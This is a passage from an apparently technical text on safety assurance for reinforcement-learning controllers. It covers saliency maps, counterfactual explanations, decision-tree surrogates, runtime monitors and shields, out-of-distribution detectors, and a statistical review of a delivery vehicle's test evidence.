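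The simplest saliency method calculates the gradient $|\partial y / \partial x_i|$, which is how much the output $y$ changes for a tiny change in input $x_i$. This can be misleading close to a hazard. Suppose a policy sets the brakes to $y = \min(1, 5/d)$, where $d$ is the distance to an obstacle in metres and 1 means full braking. At 10 m the gradient is 0.05. At 2 m the brakes are already fully on, so a tiny change in distance does not change the output and the gradient is zero. The obstacle then appears irrelevant, although it is the only reason the vehicle is braking. Perturbation methods make larger changes, such as blurring part of an image, but they can produce inputs that no real scene would.

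### Testing claims based on saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the regions of an image with the most influence on a policy's output, and people tend to read it as showing what the policy focuses on. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers about deep reinforcement learning. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Some of the 46 were impossible to test, such as the claim that a policy had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

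Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own on Atari games by changing the state of the game and recalculating the map. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which fits the popular belief that policies learn to aim the ball through tunnels. If that were why the map highlighted it, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right.

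In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by fixing it or replacing it with random numbers. Performance fell by different amounts, typically because the character died early, but the maps looked much the same for all four changes. The map therefore revealed a real dependence on the score, but not which changes would do the most harm. If a controller depends on an input with no legitimate role, the developers can remove that input and retrain the controller.

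The third claim was that the policy had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. Close enemies had looked brighter on the maps when the researchers watched the game. But over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no consistent link between brightness and distance, and moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness. An auditor relying on a few persuasive frames could have recorded false evidence about how the policy avoids collisions.

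These experiments support Atrey and colleagues' advice to use saliency maps to explore hypotheses and to test those hypotheses separately. The experiments used one training method and two games, so they don't show that saliency would fail in the same way on a controller with a few sensors.

Another difficulty is that saliency explains an action, whereas safety depends on the action's consequences. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that methods based on matching the policy's actions explain the network more than the agent, and may highlight irrelevant features. For example, a faint reading might determine whether the delivery vehicle passes an obstacle on the left or the right. The reading would be highly salient, but if both routes were safe, it would not matter for safety.

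### Counterfactual states and episode summaries

A counterfactual state answers the question "what would have had to be different?" For a policy $\pi$ in state $s$, the method looks for the realistic state $s'$ that solves

$$\min_{s'} D(s, s') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(s') \ne \pi(s)$$

where $D$ measures the size of the change. Suppose the forest drone turns left with a tree 3 m ahead. If it would have flown straight with the tree at 3.4 m, the tree's distance probably explains the turn. If a slightly lighter shadow on the ground would have had the same effect, the team has found a possible fault to test. The result depends on $D$, because a shadow may be a small change to the scene but a large one in pixels. It also describes one decision and says nothing about the rest of the flight.

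An episode summary saves reviewers from watching thousands of flights. One way to select the moments is to calculate

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In open air, every action might lead to a return between 9 and 10, so $I = 1$. Near a tree, the best action might lead to 10 and the worst to −90, so $I = 100$ and the moment goes into the summary.

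This selection is only as reliable as the estimates it uses. The CoinRun critic gave about the same value to a scene with or without a coin, so a summary based on its estimates might well leave out the moments when the character ran past a coin. If the summary includes only ordinary levels, it will show the character reaching the coin every time.

Whether either method helps reviewers is a question for an experiment with people. A useful study would give reviewers a mixture of sound policies and policies with known flaws, and ask them to predict actions in new situations and decide which policies to reject. A comparison group would see an equal number of randomly chosen clips. Suppose each reviewer judges five flawed and five sound policies, with these average results:

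| Group | Flawed policies rejected | Sound policies rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Explanations | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 10 |

Counting only the flaws caught would make the explanations look useful, but in this example they mainly made reviewers more suspicious. Asking reviewers whether they found an explanation satisfying would be even less informative. Ward and Habli distinguish satisfying explanations from faithful ones, and a safety case needs evidence that an explanation is both.

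### Editing a feature inside the network

*Understanding RL Vision* examines a CoinRun policy that failed on only about 1 level in 200. It identifies patterns of activity in one of the network's middle layers that matched coins, enemies and buzzsaws (spinning blades the character has to avoid). These patterns helped to explain individual failures. In one case, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the policy, which had no memory, moved the character into the buzzsaw's path.

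The researchers then tested their account of buzzsaws by editing the network's weights to blind it to that pattern. If the account was right, the character should hit more buzzsaws but otherwise play as before. They also ran the original network with invisible buzzsaws, to find out how often a completely blind policy would fail. Each version played 10,000 levels.

| Version | Levels failed because of a buzzsaw |
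|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% |
| Edited network | 12.76% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% |

Other kinds of failure stayed about as rare as before, so the edit affected the intended ability. But it produced only about 39 per cent of the increase caused by making the buzzsaws invisible:

$$\frac{12.76 - 0.37}{32.20 - 0.37} \approx 0.39$$

The network therefore also detected buzzsaws in ways the researchers had not identified. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map, because it confirms that the feature affects behaviour and measures how much remains unexplained.

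The same layer contained a pattern that matched coins, but when members of Langosco's team ran this network on levels with moved coins, it ignored them, as their own policies had. Although the two groups used slightly different versions of the game, the result is a reason not to treat a detector for an object as evidence that the policy aims for it.

A policy's internal features can also indicate that it has memorised its training levels. In one study, researchers trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels. On average, they rated about 20 per cent of features as interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84 per cent in those trained on 100,000. The networks trained on 100 levels completed over 99.9 per cent of those levels but only about 63 per cent of new ones. The ratings were subjective and the raters could partly guess which network they were looking at, so this evidence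 is suggestive at best. Testing a policy on new levels shows more clearly whether it has memorised its training levels.

### Why a proof about a surrogate does not transfer

A decision tree maps inputs to an action through a series of tests, such as whether an obstacle is closer than 2 m. A team can train a tree to imitate a neural network policy and then verify the tree, which is much easier than verifying the network. But the proof applies to the network only if the two behave alike throughout an episode.

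Suppose the tree chooses the same action as the policy in 99 per cent of steps, and disagreements are independent. The probability of at least one disagreement in a 500-step episode is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

| Agreement per step | 500-step episodes with a disagreement |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 39.4% |
| 99.99% | 4.9% |
| 99.999% | 0.5% |

A single action that differs from the tree's output can take the vehicle into a state that the tree would never have reached, and the proof about the tree does not cover what happens next.

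In practice, disagreements are likely to cluster in certain situations. This may leave many more episodes free of disagreement, but it can also be more dangerous. If the vehicle spends 1 per cent of its time close to obstacles, a tree could disagree with the policy at every one of those steps and still match it 99 per cent of the time overall. A tree trained on typical episodes may well be inaccurate there, because those steps make up so little of its data.

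A proof about the tree can transfer to the network if the team bounds the disagreement between them everywhere. For example, if the network's steering command never differs from the tree's by more than 0.05, the team can include a disturbance of up to 0.05 in the tree's proof. The team needs a network verifier to establish that bound, so the surrogate saves less work than it appears to. For a policy that chooses from a short list of actions, the proof must allow for every action the network might choose wherever the two could disagree.

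A surrogate is still useful for forming hypotheses. If a tree that imitates the delivery vehicle's policy uses the distance to the destination to predict when the vehicle will swerve, the team should move the obstacle and check whether the vehicle swerves at a different point.

### Deploying the tree itself

The problem of imitation disappears if the deployed policy is the tree itself. VIPER (2018) trains a neural network and then extracts a tree from it. Newer methods train a tree directly by reinforcement learning. Either way, the tree chooses one action for each box of states, as Kresse and colleagues' cruise controllers do.

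Extracting a decision tree from a policy makes proofs easier, but it doesn't make the policy safe. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used VIPER to extract 21 trees for balancing a pole on a cart and tried to prove that each was safe for 200 steps. None passed, and for 20 of them the researchers found starting states that led to failure. One tree with a nearly perfect average score failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 random episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing that fault. Such a low failure rate could meet a requirement that limits the probability of failure, but not one that forbids failure. VIPER's developers had proved their own trees correct for only ten steps, and the tree with the 12 failures also passes a ten-step check.

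VESPA tries to repair such policies. When the verifier finds a possible violation, VESPA traces it back to earlier states and starts half of the new training episodes from them. König and colleagues applied this to trees trained directly by reinforcement learning and compared the results with those of the same process without the counterexamples. In the other task in the table, an underpowered car has to drive out of a valley, and the proof must show that it reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position.

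| Task and measure | Before | VESPA | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: average steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Pole: average return, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Car: runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Car: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

The deeper proofs for the pole came with a 15 per cent drop in average return, while the car's performance improved. Verification itself may not have caused the drop. König and colleagues think a likely reason is that retraining episodes ended at step 200, although policies are scored over 500 steps. The median return after VESPA was still 492, so a minority of poor policies accounts for much of the loss.

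These figures compare trees only with other trees, so they do not measure how much performance a team would lose by replacing a neural network with a tree. The tasks are also small, with four state variables for the pole and two for the car. Even so, no run produced a full 200-step proof for the pole, and most stopped because the verifier ran out of memory. A controller with 48 sensor readings would probably need a much larger tree.

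A large tree is also hard to understand. König and colleagues' trees are seven questions deep, so each can have up to 128 endings. A reviewer can follow any single decision but may not notice that two distant branches interact badly. Jia and colleagues argue that simple models with too many inputs can also be hard to understand, although they recommend an interpretable model wherever it performs about as well as an opaque one. A team with a small control problem should therefore train a tree alongside the network and compare both against the safety requirements.

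### An audit procedure

The following procedure turns an explanation into evidence that a reviewer can check. The example explanation is that the delivery vehicle turns because its sensors detect an obstacle.

1. State the explanation as a prediction. Atrey and colleagues recommend naming the salient concept, what the policy has supposedly learned about it and the resulting behaviour. Here, the obstacle readings are salient, the policy has learned to locate obstacles, and it therefore steers away from them. If this is right, moving the obstacle from the left of the vehicle's path to the right should reverse the turn, and removing it should remove the turn. The team should write down which results would refute the explanation before running the tests.

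2. Intervene on the scene. Testers should move the obstacle in the simulator and let the simulator recalculate the readings, because editing readings one at a time can create scenes that could not exist. They should also change only one thing at a time. If they move the obstacle into an unsafe zone, a different turn could be a response to either.

3. Measure agreement near hazards separately. The result should state how often the prediction was correct with an obstacle close by, as well as overall. If the prediction holds in 299 independent scenes of this kind without an exception, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in less than 1 per cent of them.

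4. Test whether the method detects a planted flaw. As with planted faults for search tools, the team makes copies of the policy with known defects. It could train one copy with the obstacle always halfway to the destination, and confirm by moving the obstacle that this copy has learned the wrong cue. Auditors then examine flawed and sound copies without knowing which is which. If they cannot tell the copies apart, a clean result for the real policy means very little.

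5. Record what the explanation did not account for. This includes failed predictions, untested conditions and any effect that remained after an edit, such as the 61 per cent in the buzzsaw experiment. The record should also list explanations the team tried and abandoned, because someone who examines enough maps will eventually find one that looks sensible.

### How much weight explanations deserve

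The main argument for counting explanations as safety evidence is that they could justify conclusions about untested conditions, which a confidence bound cannot do. If a team knew that the vehicle avoided obstacles using only the obstacle readings, the team would have reason to expect the same behaviour on a site with a different layout.

Moving the coin exposes the fault in CoinRun without a saliency map, so the assurance case could report that test on its own. This is a fair reason not to present the map as evidence, but somebody still has to think of moving the coin. In a controller with dozens of inputs, an explanation may lead the team to the right test.

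A more serious concern is that an explanation may falsely reassure a reviewer, who may then ask for fewer tests. Ward and Habli cite work showing that explanations can mislead people even when they closely match a model's outputs. Several quite different explanations may fit equally well, an explanation may not capture cause and effect, and a small change to the input may produce a very different one.

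The weight an explanation deserves therefore depends on whether the team has tested it and what the tests showed. A prediction confirmed by intervention supports claim 3, that the policy meets its requirements, but only under the conditions tested. A refuted prediction is a reason to doubt the assurance case until the team understands the behaviour. The team should not use an untested explanation to justify running fewer test episodes or widening the operating conditions.

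Sometimes a team can prove part of an explanation. For a small network, a verifier may be able to show that changing a supposedly irrelevant input across its whole range never changes the action, whatever the other inputs are. This result is a single-step property, and it holds even if the explanation is wrong in other respects.

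## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Tests, proofs and audits all leave some chance that the policy will choose a dangerous action in service. Claim 5 of the assurance case is that protection works when this happens. The usual protection is a runtime monitor, which checks each action the policy proposes before it reaches the motors and replaces it if it would lead to danger. The monitor, and any backup controller it uses, should be simple enough for engineers to assure by conventional means. Aerospace engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance.

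### Three ways to override a policy

A docking task from Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, shows how the main forms differ. A 12 kg spacecraft approaches another one and must obey a speed limit that falls with the distance $d$ in metres:

$$v \le 0.2 + 0.00205\,d$$

At 100 m the limit is about 0.405 m/s. Suppose the craft is moving at 0.40 m/s and the policy commands full thrust of 1 N towards the target. Ignoring orbital effects, the craft would reach 0.48 m/s one second later and exceed the limit.

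- **Switching.** The monitor rejects the command and gives control to a backup controller, which might fire the thrusters in reverse.
- **Minimal correction.** The monitor finds the permitted action $u$ closest to the policy's action, by minimising $\|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2$ subject to barrier conditions like those in a closed-loop proof. Here it would cut the thrust to about 0.055 N, which brings the craft just up to the limit.
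- **Shielding.** The monitor uses a finite model of states and actions to block the dangerous ones. If the policy can choose only full thrust forwards, no thrust or full reverse, the shield blocks forward thrust and leaves the other two.

The monitor has to keep the system in a safe set, from which some action always leads to another state in the set. Checking only that the next state obeys the limits is not enough, because the system may already be in the losing set, where a violation is unavoidable. Hamilton and colleagues' written definition requires only this check, which would guarantee just one step. Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, or the monitor can simulate the proposed action followed by the backup controller. For a pendulum, Hamilton and colleagues' monitor simulated up to 100 steps, or five seconds. Simulation avoids defining the set but takes more computing at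 every step.

### The evidence for a monitor

With a monitor, the assurance case depends mainly on three new claims: the monitor detects danger early enough, the backup controller can recover from every state where it takes over, and switching between the learned and backup controllers is safe. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) applied assurance arguments to a neural network aircraft controller with a minimal-correction filter. They consider such networks difficult or impossible to certify under US military airworthiness criteria.

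Anyone can check a simple monitor's rules by hand. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) protect a car-following policy with two braking rules. One starts to brake when the time headway (the gap divided by the car's own speed) falls to 1.6 seconds. The other starts when the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) falls to 2.5 seconds. The car applies the hardest braking commanded by the policy or either rule.

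These rules may act too late on a slippery road. Suppose a faulty policy holds 40 m/s while approaching a car doing 17 m/s, with a friction coefficient of 0.4. That speed for the car ahead and that friction are both at the edge of the ranges in Kuutti and colleagues' simulations. The headway rule acts first, at a gap of 64 m. But the tyres can slow the car by only about 3.9 m/s², so losing the extra 23 m/s takes 67 m even with full braking from the start, and the rule begins with 20 per cent. More generally, if $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $a$ the available braking, $\tau$ the total delay and $e$ the largest error in the measured gap, the monitor must act while the measured gap is at least

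$$\frac{\Delta v^2}{2a} + \Delta v\,\tau + e$$

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and an error of 2 m, this comes to 74 m.

The headway rule could also make a car brake and release repeatedly when its headway hovers around 1.6 seconds, where the braking jumps from zero to 20 per cent. A latched monitor avoids this by keeping control until the system meets a separate condition for handing it back, such as a headway of two seconds.

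| Claim | What could defeat it | Evidence before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects danger early enough | Sensor error, late data, a slow calculation | Measured error bounds, the longest computing time on the final hardware, tests with deliberately dangerous commands |
| The backup controller can recover | Weak brakes, strong wind, a state outside its design range | A closed-loop proof or tests from the edge of the safe set, with the worst permitted disturbances |
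| The switch is safe | A sudden jump in the command, repeated switching, a policy that resumes in an unfamiliar state | Whole episodes with forced handovers in both directions, and a limit on switches per minute |

The team must also check that the monitor enforces the right limit. In the docking task, the monitor allows speeds up to 0.241 m/s at a distance of 20 m, but any arrival there above 0.2 m/s counts as a crash. A craft could therefore crash without exceeding the monitor's limit.

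### The model behind each guarantee

A monitor has to predict what an action will lead to, so its guarantee is only as good as its model. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, present a shield that works with several levels of knowledge. It trains a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. At step $t$ it lets an action through only if

$$P(\text{unsafe later} \mid \text{this action now, backup policy afterwards}) < \epsilon_t, \qquad \sum_t \epsilon_t \le \epsilon$$

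where $\epsilon$ is the risk allowed for the whole episode. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The backup policy must itself meet the limit $\epsilon$ from every starting state.

Dividing the risk equally between steps makes the shield very strict. If the forest drone makes 50 decisions per second for ten minutes, its limit of 1 violation in 1,000 flights allows each decision a risk of only 1 in 30 million. Goodall and Belardinelli instead subtract only each step's immediate risk from the total. Their shield can also enforce rules about sequences of events, such as a rule in a submarine game to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

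| Protection | Model it needs | Guarantee if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Switching or minimal correction with a precomputed safe set | Equations of motion and bounds on disturbances | The system stays in the safe set |
| Switching based on simulation | Equations accurate enough to predict the backup controller's path | The backup controller is safe for the period simulated |
| Classical shield | A finite model of everything the environment might do that matters for safety | The rule holds |
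| RECREG, exact | The true probability of every transition | The risk stays within $\epsilon$ from the first training episode |
| RECREG, model-based | Transition probabilities estimated from enough visits to every state and action | The same, with a stated confidence |
| RECREG, model-free | No model, but learned risk estimates that have converged | The risk stays within $\epsilon$ after convergence |
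| RECREG with deep networks | An accurate learned model of the environment | The earlier results carry over |

All of RECREG's guarantees for small, finite problems also assume that the consequences of an unsafe action appear within a known number of steps.

The sufficient number of visits in Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem can be enormous. For a model with 100 states, four actions, a ten-step horizon and a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step, it is around 90 billion visits to each state-action pair at 95 per cent confidence, ignoring a constant factor. Far fewer visits may be enough in practice, but the theorem would not apply.

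Even a shield proved safe with a known model is worth testing. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact version of RECREG with an earlier shield, ProbShield, on four small problems. RECREG's measured probability of staying safe was 0.951 on one problem that required 0.96, and ProbShield's was 0.985 on another that required 0.99. Both shortfalls are within the reported margins of error, so chance may explain them, but a safety team would run more episodes to rule out a programming mistake.

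In the submarine game, the deep version scored higher than the methods it was compared with and had few violations. A real controller would most likely need the deep version. That version's guarantee depends on a learned model, which the team would have to validate like any other simulator.

### A hazard analysis of a protected neural network

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A minimal-correction filter keeps the wingman away from the lead and inside the test range. A separate envelope monitor checks quantities such as speed, angle of attack and load. If any of these goes out of bounds, the monitor disconnects the network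 and the filter, and a safety pilot on board takes over. The pilot can also take over at any other time.

Many of the scenarios they found would be dangerous even with a faultless network:

- A sensor error corrupts the aircraft's position report. The network, the filter and the envelope monitor all use this report, so one fault can mislead all three. The pilot can at least look out of the window.
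- The filter's calculation overruns its time slot and the correction arrives late.
- The filter sends a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots.
- Someone switches the filter off and then on again when the aircraft are already too close, and no safe command exists.
- The filter's manoeuvre exceeds the envelope monitor's limits, which disconnects the filter just when it is needed.
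- The filter steers the wingman into the lead's jet wash, which it does not take into account.

The proposed remedies are mostly conventional: a shared clock, checks for unreasonable values, duplicate calculations and a default to pilot control. The filter must also stay within the envelope monitor's limits. The plan includes tests in which a scripted controller replaces the network. This is a good way to test a monitor because a script can fly towards the lead on purpose, which a well-trained network might never do.

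Even the safety pilot, the last resort, can fail. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student who passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A filter that turned that hard to avoid a collision could disable the pilot meant to back it up, so the Have Leash requirements limit the filter's manoeuvres to what a pilot can tolerate.

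Hobbs and colleagues call for acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms but do not set any. They report no flights and describe the detailed requirements as work in progress. An assurance team can use their analysis as a list of faults to inject in tests, but not as evidence that a filter works.

### Whether policies come to depend on the monitor

Developers can also run the monitor during training, which prevents crashes while the policy explores. But the policy may then never learn to avoid danger by itself. To test this, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, monitor and training method. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They ran each finished policy 100 times, with and without the monitor.

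One study concluded that policies trained with a runtime monitor sometimes become dependent on it, and that the random seed affects which ones do. In two-dimensional docking with a monitor that simulates the backup controller, policies trained with the PPO algorithm succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes with the monitor and 34 per cent without it. When training penalised each intervention by the monitor, the figures were 73 and 46 per cent. Dependence was less common with SAC, an algorithm that explores more widely.

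Success rates measure only part of the problem. The next table shows PPO results for the same docking task with a switching monitor that uses a precomputed safe set.

| Training method | Success with monitor | Success without | Interventions per episode with monitor | Violations per episode without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
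| Monitor | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Monitor, learning from corrected actions | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

Policies trained with the monitor but no penalty depend on the monitor to stay within the speed limits. Without it, they dock almost as often but break a speed limit on about two thirds of their steps. Policies trained with neither the monitor nor the penalty break the limits on about half of their steps. The penalty therefore accounts for most of the safe behaviour, which agrees with Hamilton and colleagues' conclusion that a well-designed reward generally matters more than safe exploration.

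Kuutti and colleagues also penalised their policy when it triggered the braking rules, and found that training with the rules made the policy safer when it later drove without them. Hamilton and colleagues left sensor noise and real hardware to later work. A team with one frozen policy can check whether it depends on the monitor by switching the monitor off in the simulator and counting violations as well as successes.

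### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A monitor checks an action against a known limit. An out-of-distribution detector instead estimates whether the current situation differs from those in training, but does not establish whether the situation is dangerous. *Guaranteeing Out-of-distribution Detection In Deep RL Via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and Das, 2025) states that researchers have not agreed on what "out of distribution" means in reinforcement learning.

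A common way to detect unfamiliar states is to train several networks on different samples of the experience and compare their estimates of the expected return $Q_k(s,a)$. The estimates should be close in familiar states, but they tend to diverge in unfamiliar ones because the training data does not constrain them there. The system takes the action with the highest average estimate if the variance is below a threshold, and otherwise uses a backup policy. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that ensembles performed best of three methods when the physics of the task changed or the observations were corrupted.

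Networks can also disagree for harmless reasons. If half of them would pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, both routes may be fine. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, count how many networks choose each action and subtract the disagreement found in the most similar familiar situation. They developed this method on simple grid worlds. It is more dangerous when networks agree on a wrong action, which can happen when they were all trained in the same simulator. If a drone carries an unexpectedly heavy load, its first few readings may look normal, and the networks may agree on a turn the drone can no longer make.

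*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) studies how such detectors affect the safety of the whole system. It compares several detectors and finds it difficult to separate harmless unfamiliar events from potentially unsafe ones. It also finds that standard evaluations can be misleading, depending on how "unknown" is defined.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 of 10,000 missions involve unfamiliar conditions. Without a detector, 40 of these end in an accident, and another 10 accidents happen in familiar conditions, for a total of 50. A detector hands each mission it flags to a backup controller, which has its own accident rate.

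| Detector | Handovers | Accidents if the backup fails 1 time in 200 | Accidents if it fails 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Flags 90% of unfamiliar missions, harmless and dangerous alike, and 2% of familiar ones | 376 | 16 | 33 |
| Flags all the harmless unfamiliar missions but half of the dangerous ones, and 2% of familiar ones | 376 | 32 | 49 |
| Flags 90% of unfamiliar missions, harmless and dangerous alike, and 20% of familiar ones | 2,140 | 23 | 119 |

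Of the 16 accidents with the detector in the second row, 4 come from dangers it missed, about 10 happen in familiar conditions, and 2 are caused by the backup controller. The detector in the third row also flags 180 of the 200 unfamiliar missions, so a standard evaluation would give both detectors the same score, but the third-row detector leaves twice as many accidents. With frequent false alarms and a poor backup controller, the detector more than doubles the original accident rate. The assurance case should therefore report how many *dangerous* situations the detector catches and how safe the backup controller is in the situations that trigger a handover.

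### Does a good monitor make evidence about the policy unnecessary?

For the hazards it covers, a monitor that works whatever the policy does reduces the need to test the policy but doesn't remove it. The team can accept a much higher rate of these failures from the policy than it could without protection. Goodall and Belardinelli's proof supports relying less on policy testing, because it holds for any policy that the shield protects.

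The team still needs to know how often the policy relies on the monitor. Suppose the monitor fails 1 in every 10,000 times it is needed, independently each time. A docking policy that needs 242 interventions per episode would then have an unprotected violation in about 2.4 per cent of episodes, compared with about 0.01 per cent for a policy that needs 1.1.

Frequent interventions also make a system less useful. When Hamilton and colleagues trained two-dimensional docking policies with PPO on corrected actions, the switching monitor with a precomputed safe set intervened at almost every step and none of the policies docked. An operator whose drone keeps stopping for no visible reason may be tempted to switch the monitor off or loosen its limits.

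The argument fails for hazards the monitor was not designed to handle. Kuutti and colleagues' rules can only add braking, and their simulation had two cars in a single lane. On a real motorway, the rules would not stop a policy from braking hard for no reason in front of a lorry. The team should record which monitor covers each hazard in the analysis. If no monitor covers a hazard, only the policy's own tests and proofs can support the claim.

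Some tasks also have no safe way to stop. A car can often pull over and park, but an aircraft in flight cannot. The uncrewed aircraft that Have Leash is meant to prepare for would also have no safety pilot to take over. The insulin controller's backup has to keep dosing, perhaps less well than the main controller, until someone can help.

In such tasks, every handover carries a risk, and the policy determines how often handovers happen. Suppose an insulin device's backup schedule has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of causing serious harm, and each handover lasts eight hours. A policy that triggers one handover every 100 days adds a risk of about 8 in a million per day. A policy that triggers one every night adds about 800 in a million per day, even if the monitor and the switch work perfectly.

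## Reviewing a complete case

The delivery vehicle is a good review exercise because Imrie and colleagues published its requirements, test plans and results together, and rejected their own controller. They built the example to demonstrate AMLAS-RL and did not plan to put the vehicle into service, but an assessor can still treat the example as a submission and check whether the evidence supports each claim.

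### The delivery vehicle's evidence

The vehicle uses one of its 250 units of energy per timestep. The destination, the unsafe zones and the obstacle are in new random positions on each mission. A hazard study found that about 20 timesteps in the zones over a mission could put the goods at substantial risk, and that retrieving a damaged vehicle is risky for the people who do it. The team set three safety requirements:

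- SR1: the vehicle reaches the destination with energy left with a probability of at least 0.6.
- SR2: it is not in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps.
- SR3: it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1".

The developers trained the 48-input policy for 500 episodes and then ran 1,000 internal trials. A separate team ran 500 more random trials, plus 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. This team also used 5,000 trials to estimate a finite model of the vehicle's behaviour and analysed that model with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

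| Measure | Internal trials (1,000) | Random trials (500) | Near-obstacle trials (250) | Model check (from 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived with energy left | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle performs poorly near the obstacle, where it fails SR1 and SR2. They advise returning to stage three to reconsider the training and test plans. A reviewer should object to their reading of the other three columns as agreeing with the requirements.

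### What the figures establish

A success rate of 60.2 per cent is above 60, but a vehicle with a true success rate of 58 per cent would score at least that well in about 8 per cent of such tests. The binomial bounds used for test episodes show how much each set of trials establishes, at 95 per cent confidence for each figure.

| Trials | Arrival rate is at least | Collision rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
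| Internal (1,000) | 57.6% | 9.1% |
| Random (500) | 57.1% | 7.4% |
| Near obstacle (250) | 52.2% | 11.0% |
| Used for the model (5,000) | 59.2% | 6.4% |

The last row assumes that the model's percentages match the raw results of its 5,000 trials. No row establishes an arrival rate of 60 per cent, and neither does pooling all 6,500 random trials, which gives a lower bound of 59.4 per cent. To pass with 1,000 trials, the vehicle would have needed about 626 successes instead of 602.

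More trials would help only if the vehicle really is better than the limit. If its true success rate is 61 per cent, the team needs $n$ trials for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating 60, where

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} + 0.842\sqrt{0.61 \times 0.39}}{0.61 - 0.60}\right)^2 \approx 14{,}800$$

That is practical in a simulator. On a physical vehicle, it would make more sense to improve the policy until it is well within the limit.

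The 144 successes in 250 near-obstacle trials don't prove that the vehicle's true success rate is below 60 per cent. A vehicle with a true rate of exactly 60 per cent would do that badly about one time in four. But the developers have to show that the requirement holds, and they have not. The collision rate in these trials looks acceptable at 7.6 per cent, but its upper bound is 11 per cent, so the trials don't show that SR3 is met either.

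SR2 needs a different measurement because it limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 timesteps, which the hazard study counted over a whole mission, and the results give only averages. The average over the 500 random missions was 15.51, so anywhere from 0 to 369 of them could have exceeded the limit. Near the obstacle the average was 23.48, so at least one mission there must have exceeded it. The developers recorded the time in unsafe zones for each training episode, and doing the same for each trial would let them count the violations.

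SR3 can be read in several ways. The team evidently meant that the probability of a collision on each mission is at most 0.1, because that is what its model check tests. Read literally, SR3 could also mean that the vehicle has a 0.1 probability of avoiding a collision, or it could limit the chance of any collision over a series of missions. At a collision probability of 5.4 per cent per mission, a site running ten missions a day would have at least one collision on about 43 per cent of days. The requirement should state the limit and the exposure it applies to.

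The printed collision rate of 7.56 per cent cannot be right for 1,000 trials, because it would mean 75.6 collisions. Perhaps the developers averaged several batches or ran a different number of trials. The difference is too small to matter for SR3, but the assessor should ask for the log, because the mismatch may mean that the table and the test plan describe different experiments.

No requirement covers the hazard that a vehicle may become stranded inside an unsafe zone. In the random trials, 60.8 per cent of missions ended in arrival and 5.4 per cent in a collision. The remaining third presumably ran out of energy. Successful missions in the internal trials used only 89 units of energy on average, which suggests that many of the others were stuck or circling and would not have arrived with slightly more. When a vehicle stops in an unsafe zone, the trial and its count of timesteps end, but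 real goods would stay exposed until somebody went in to fetch them.

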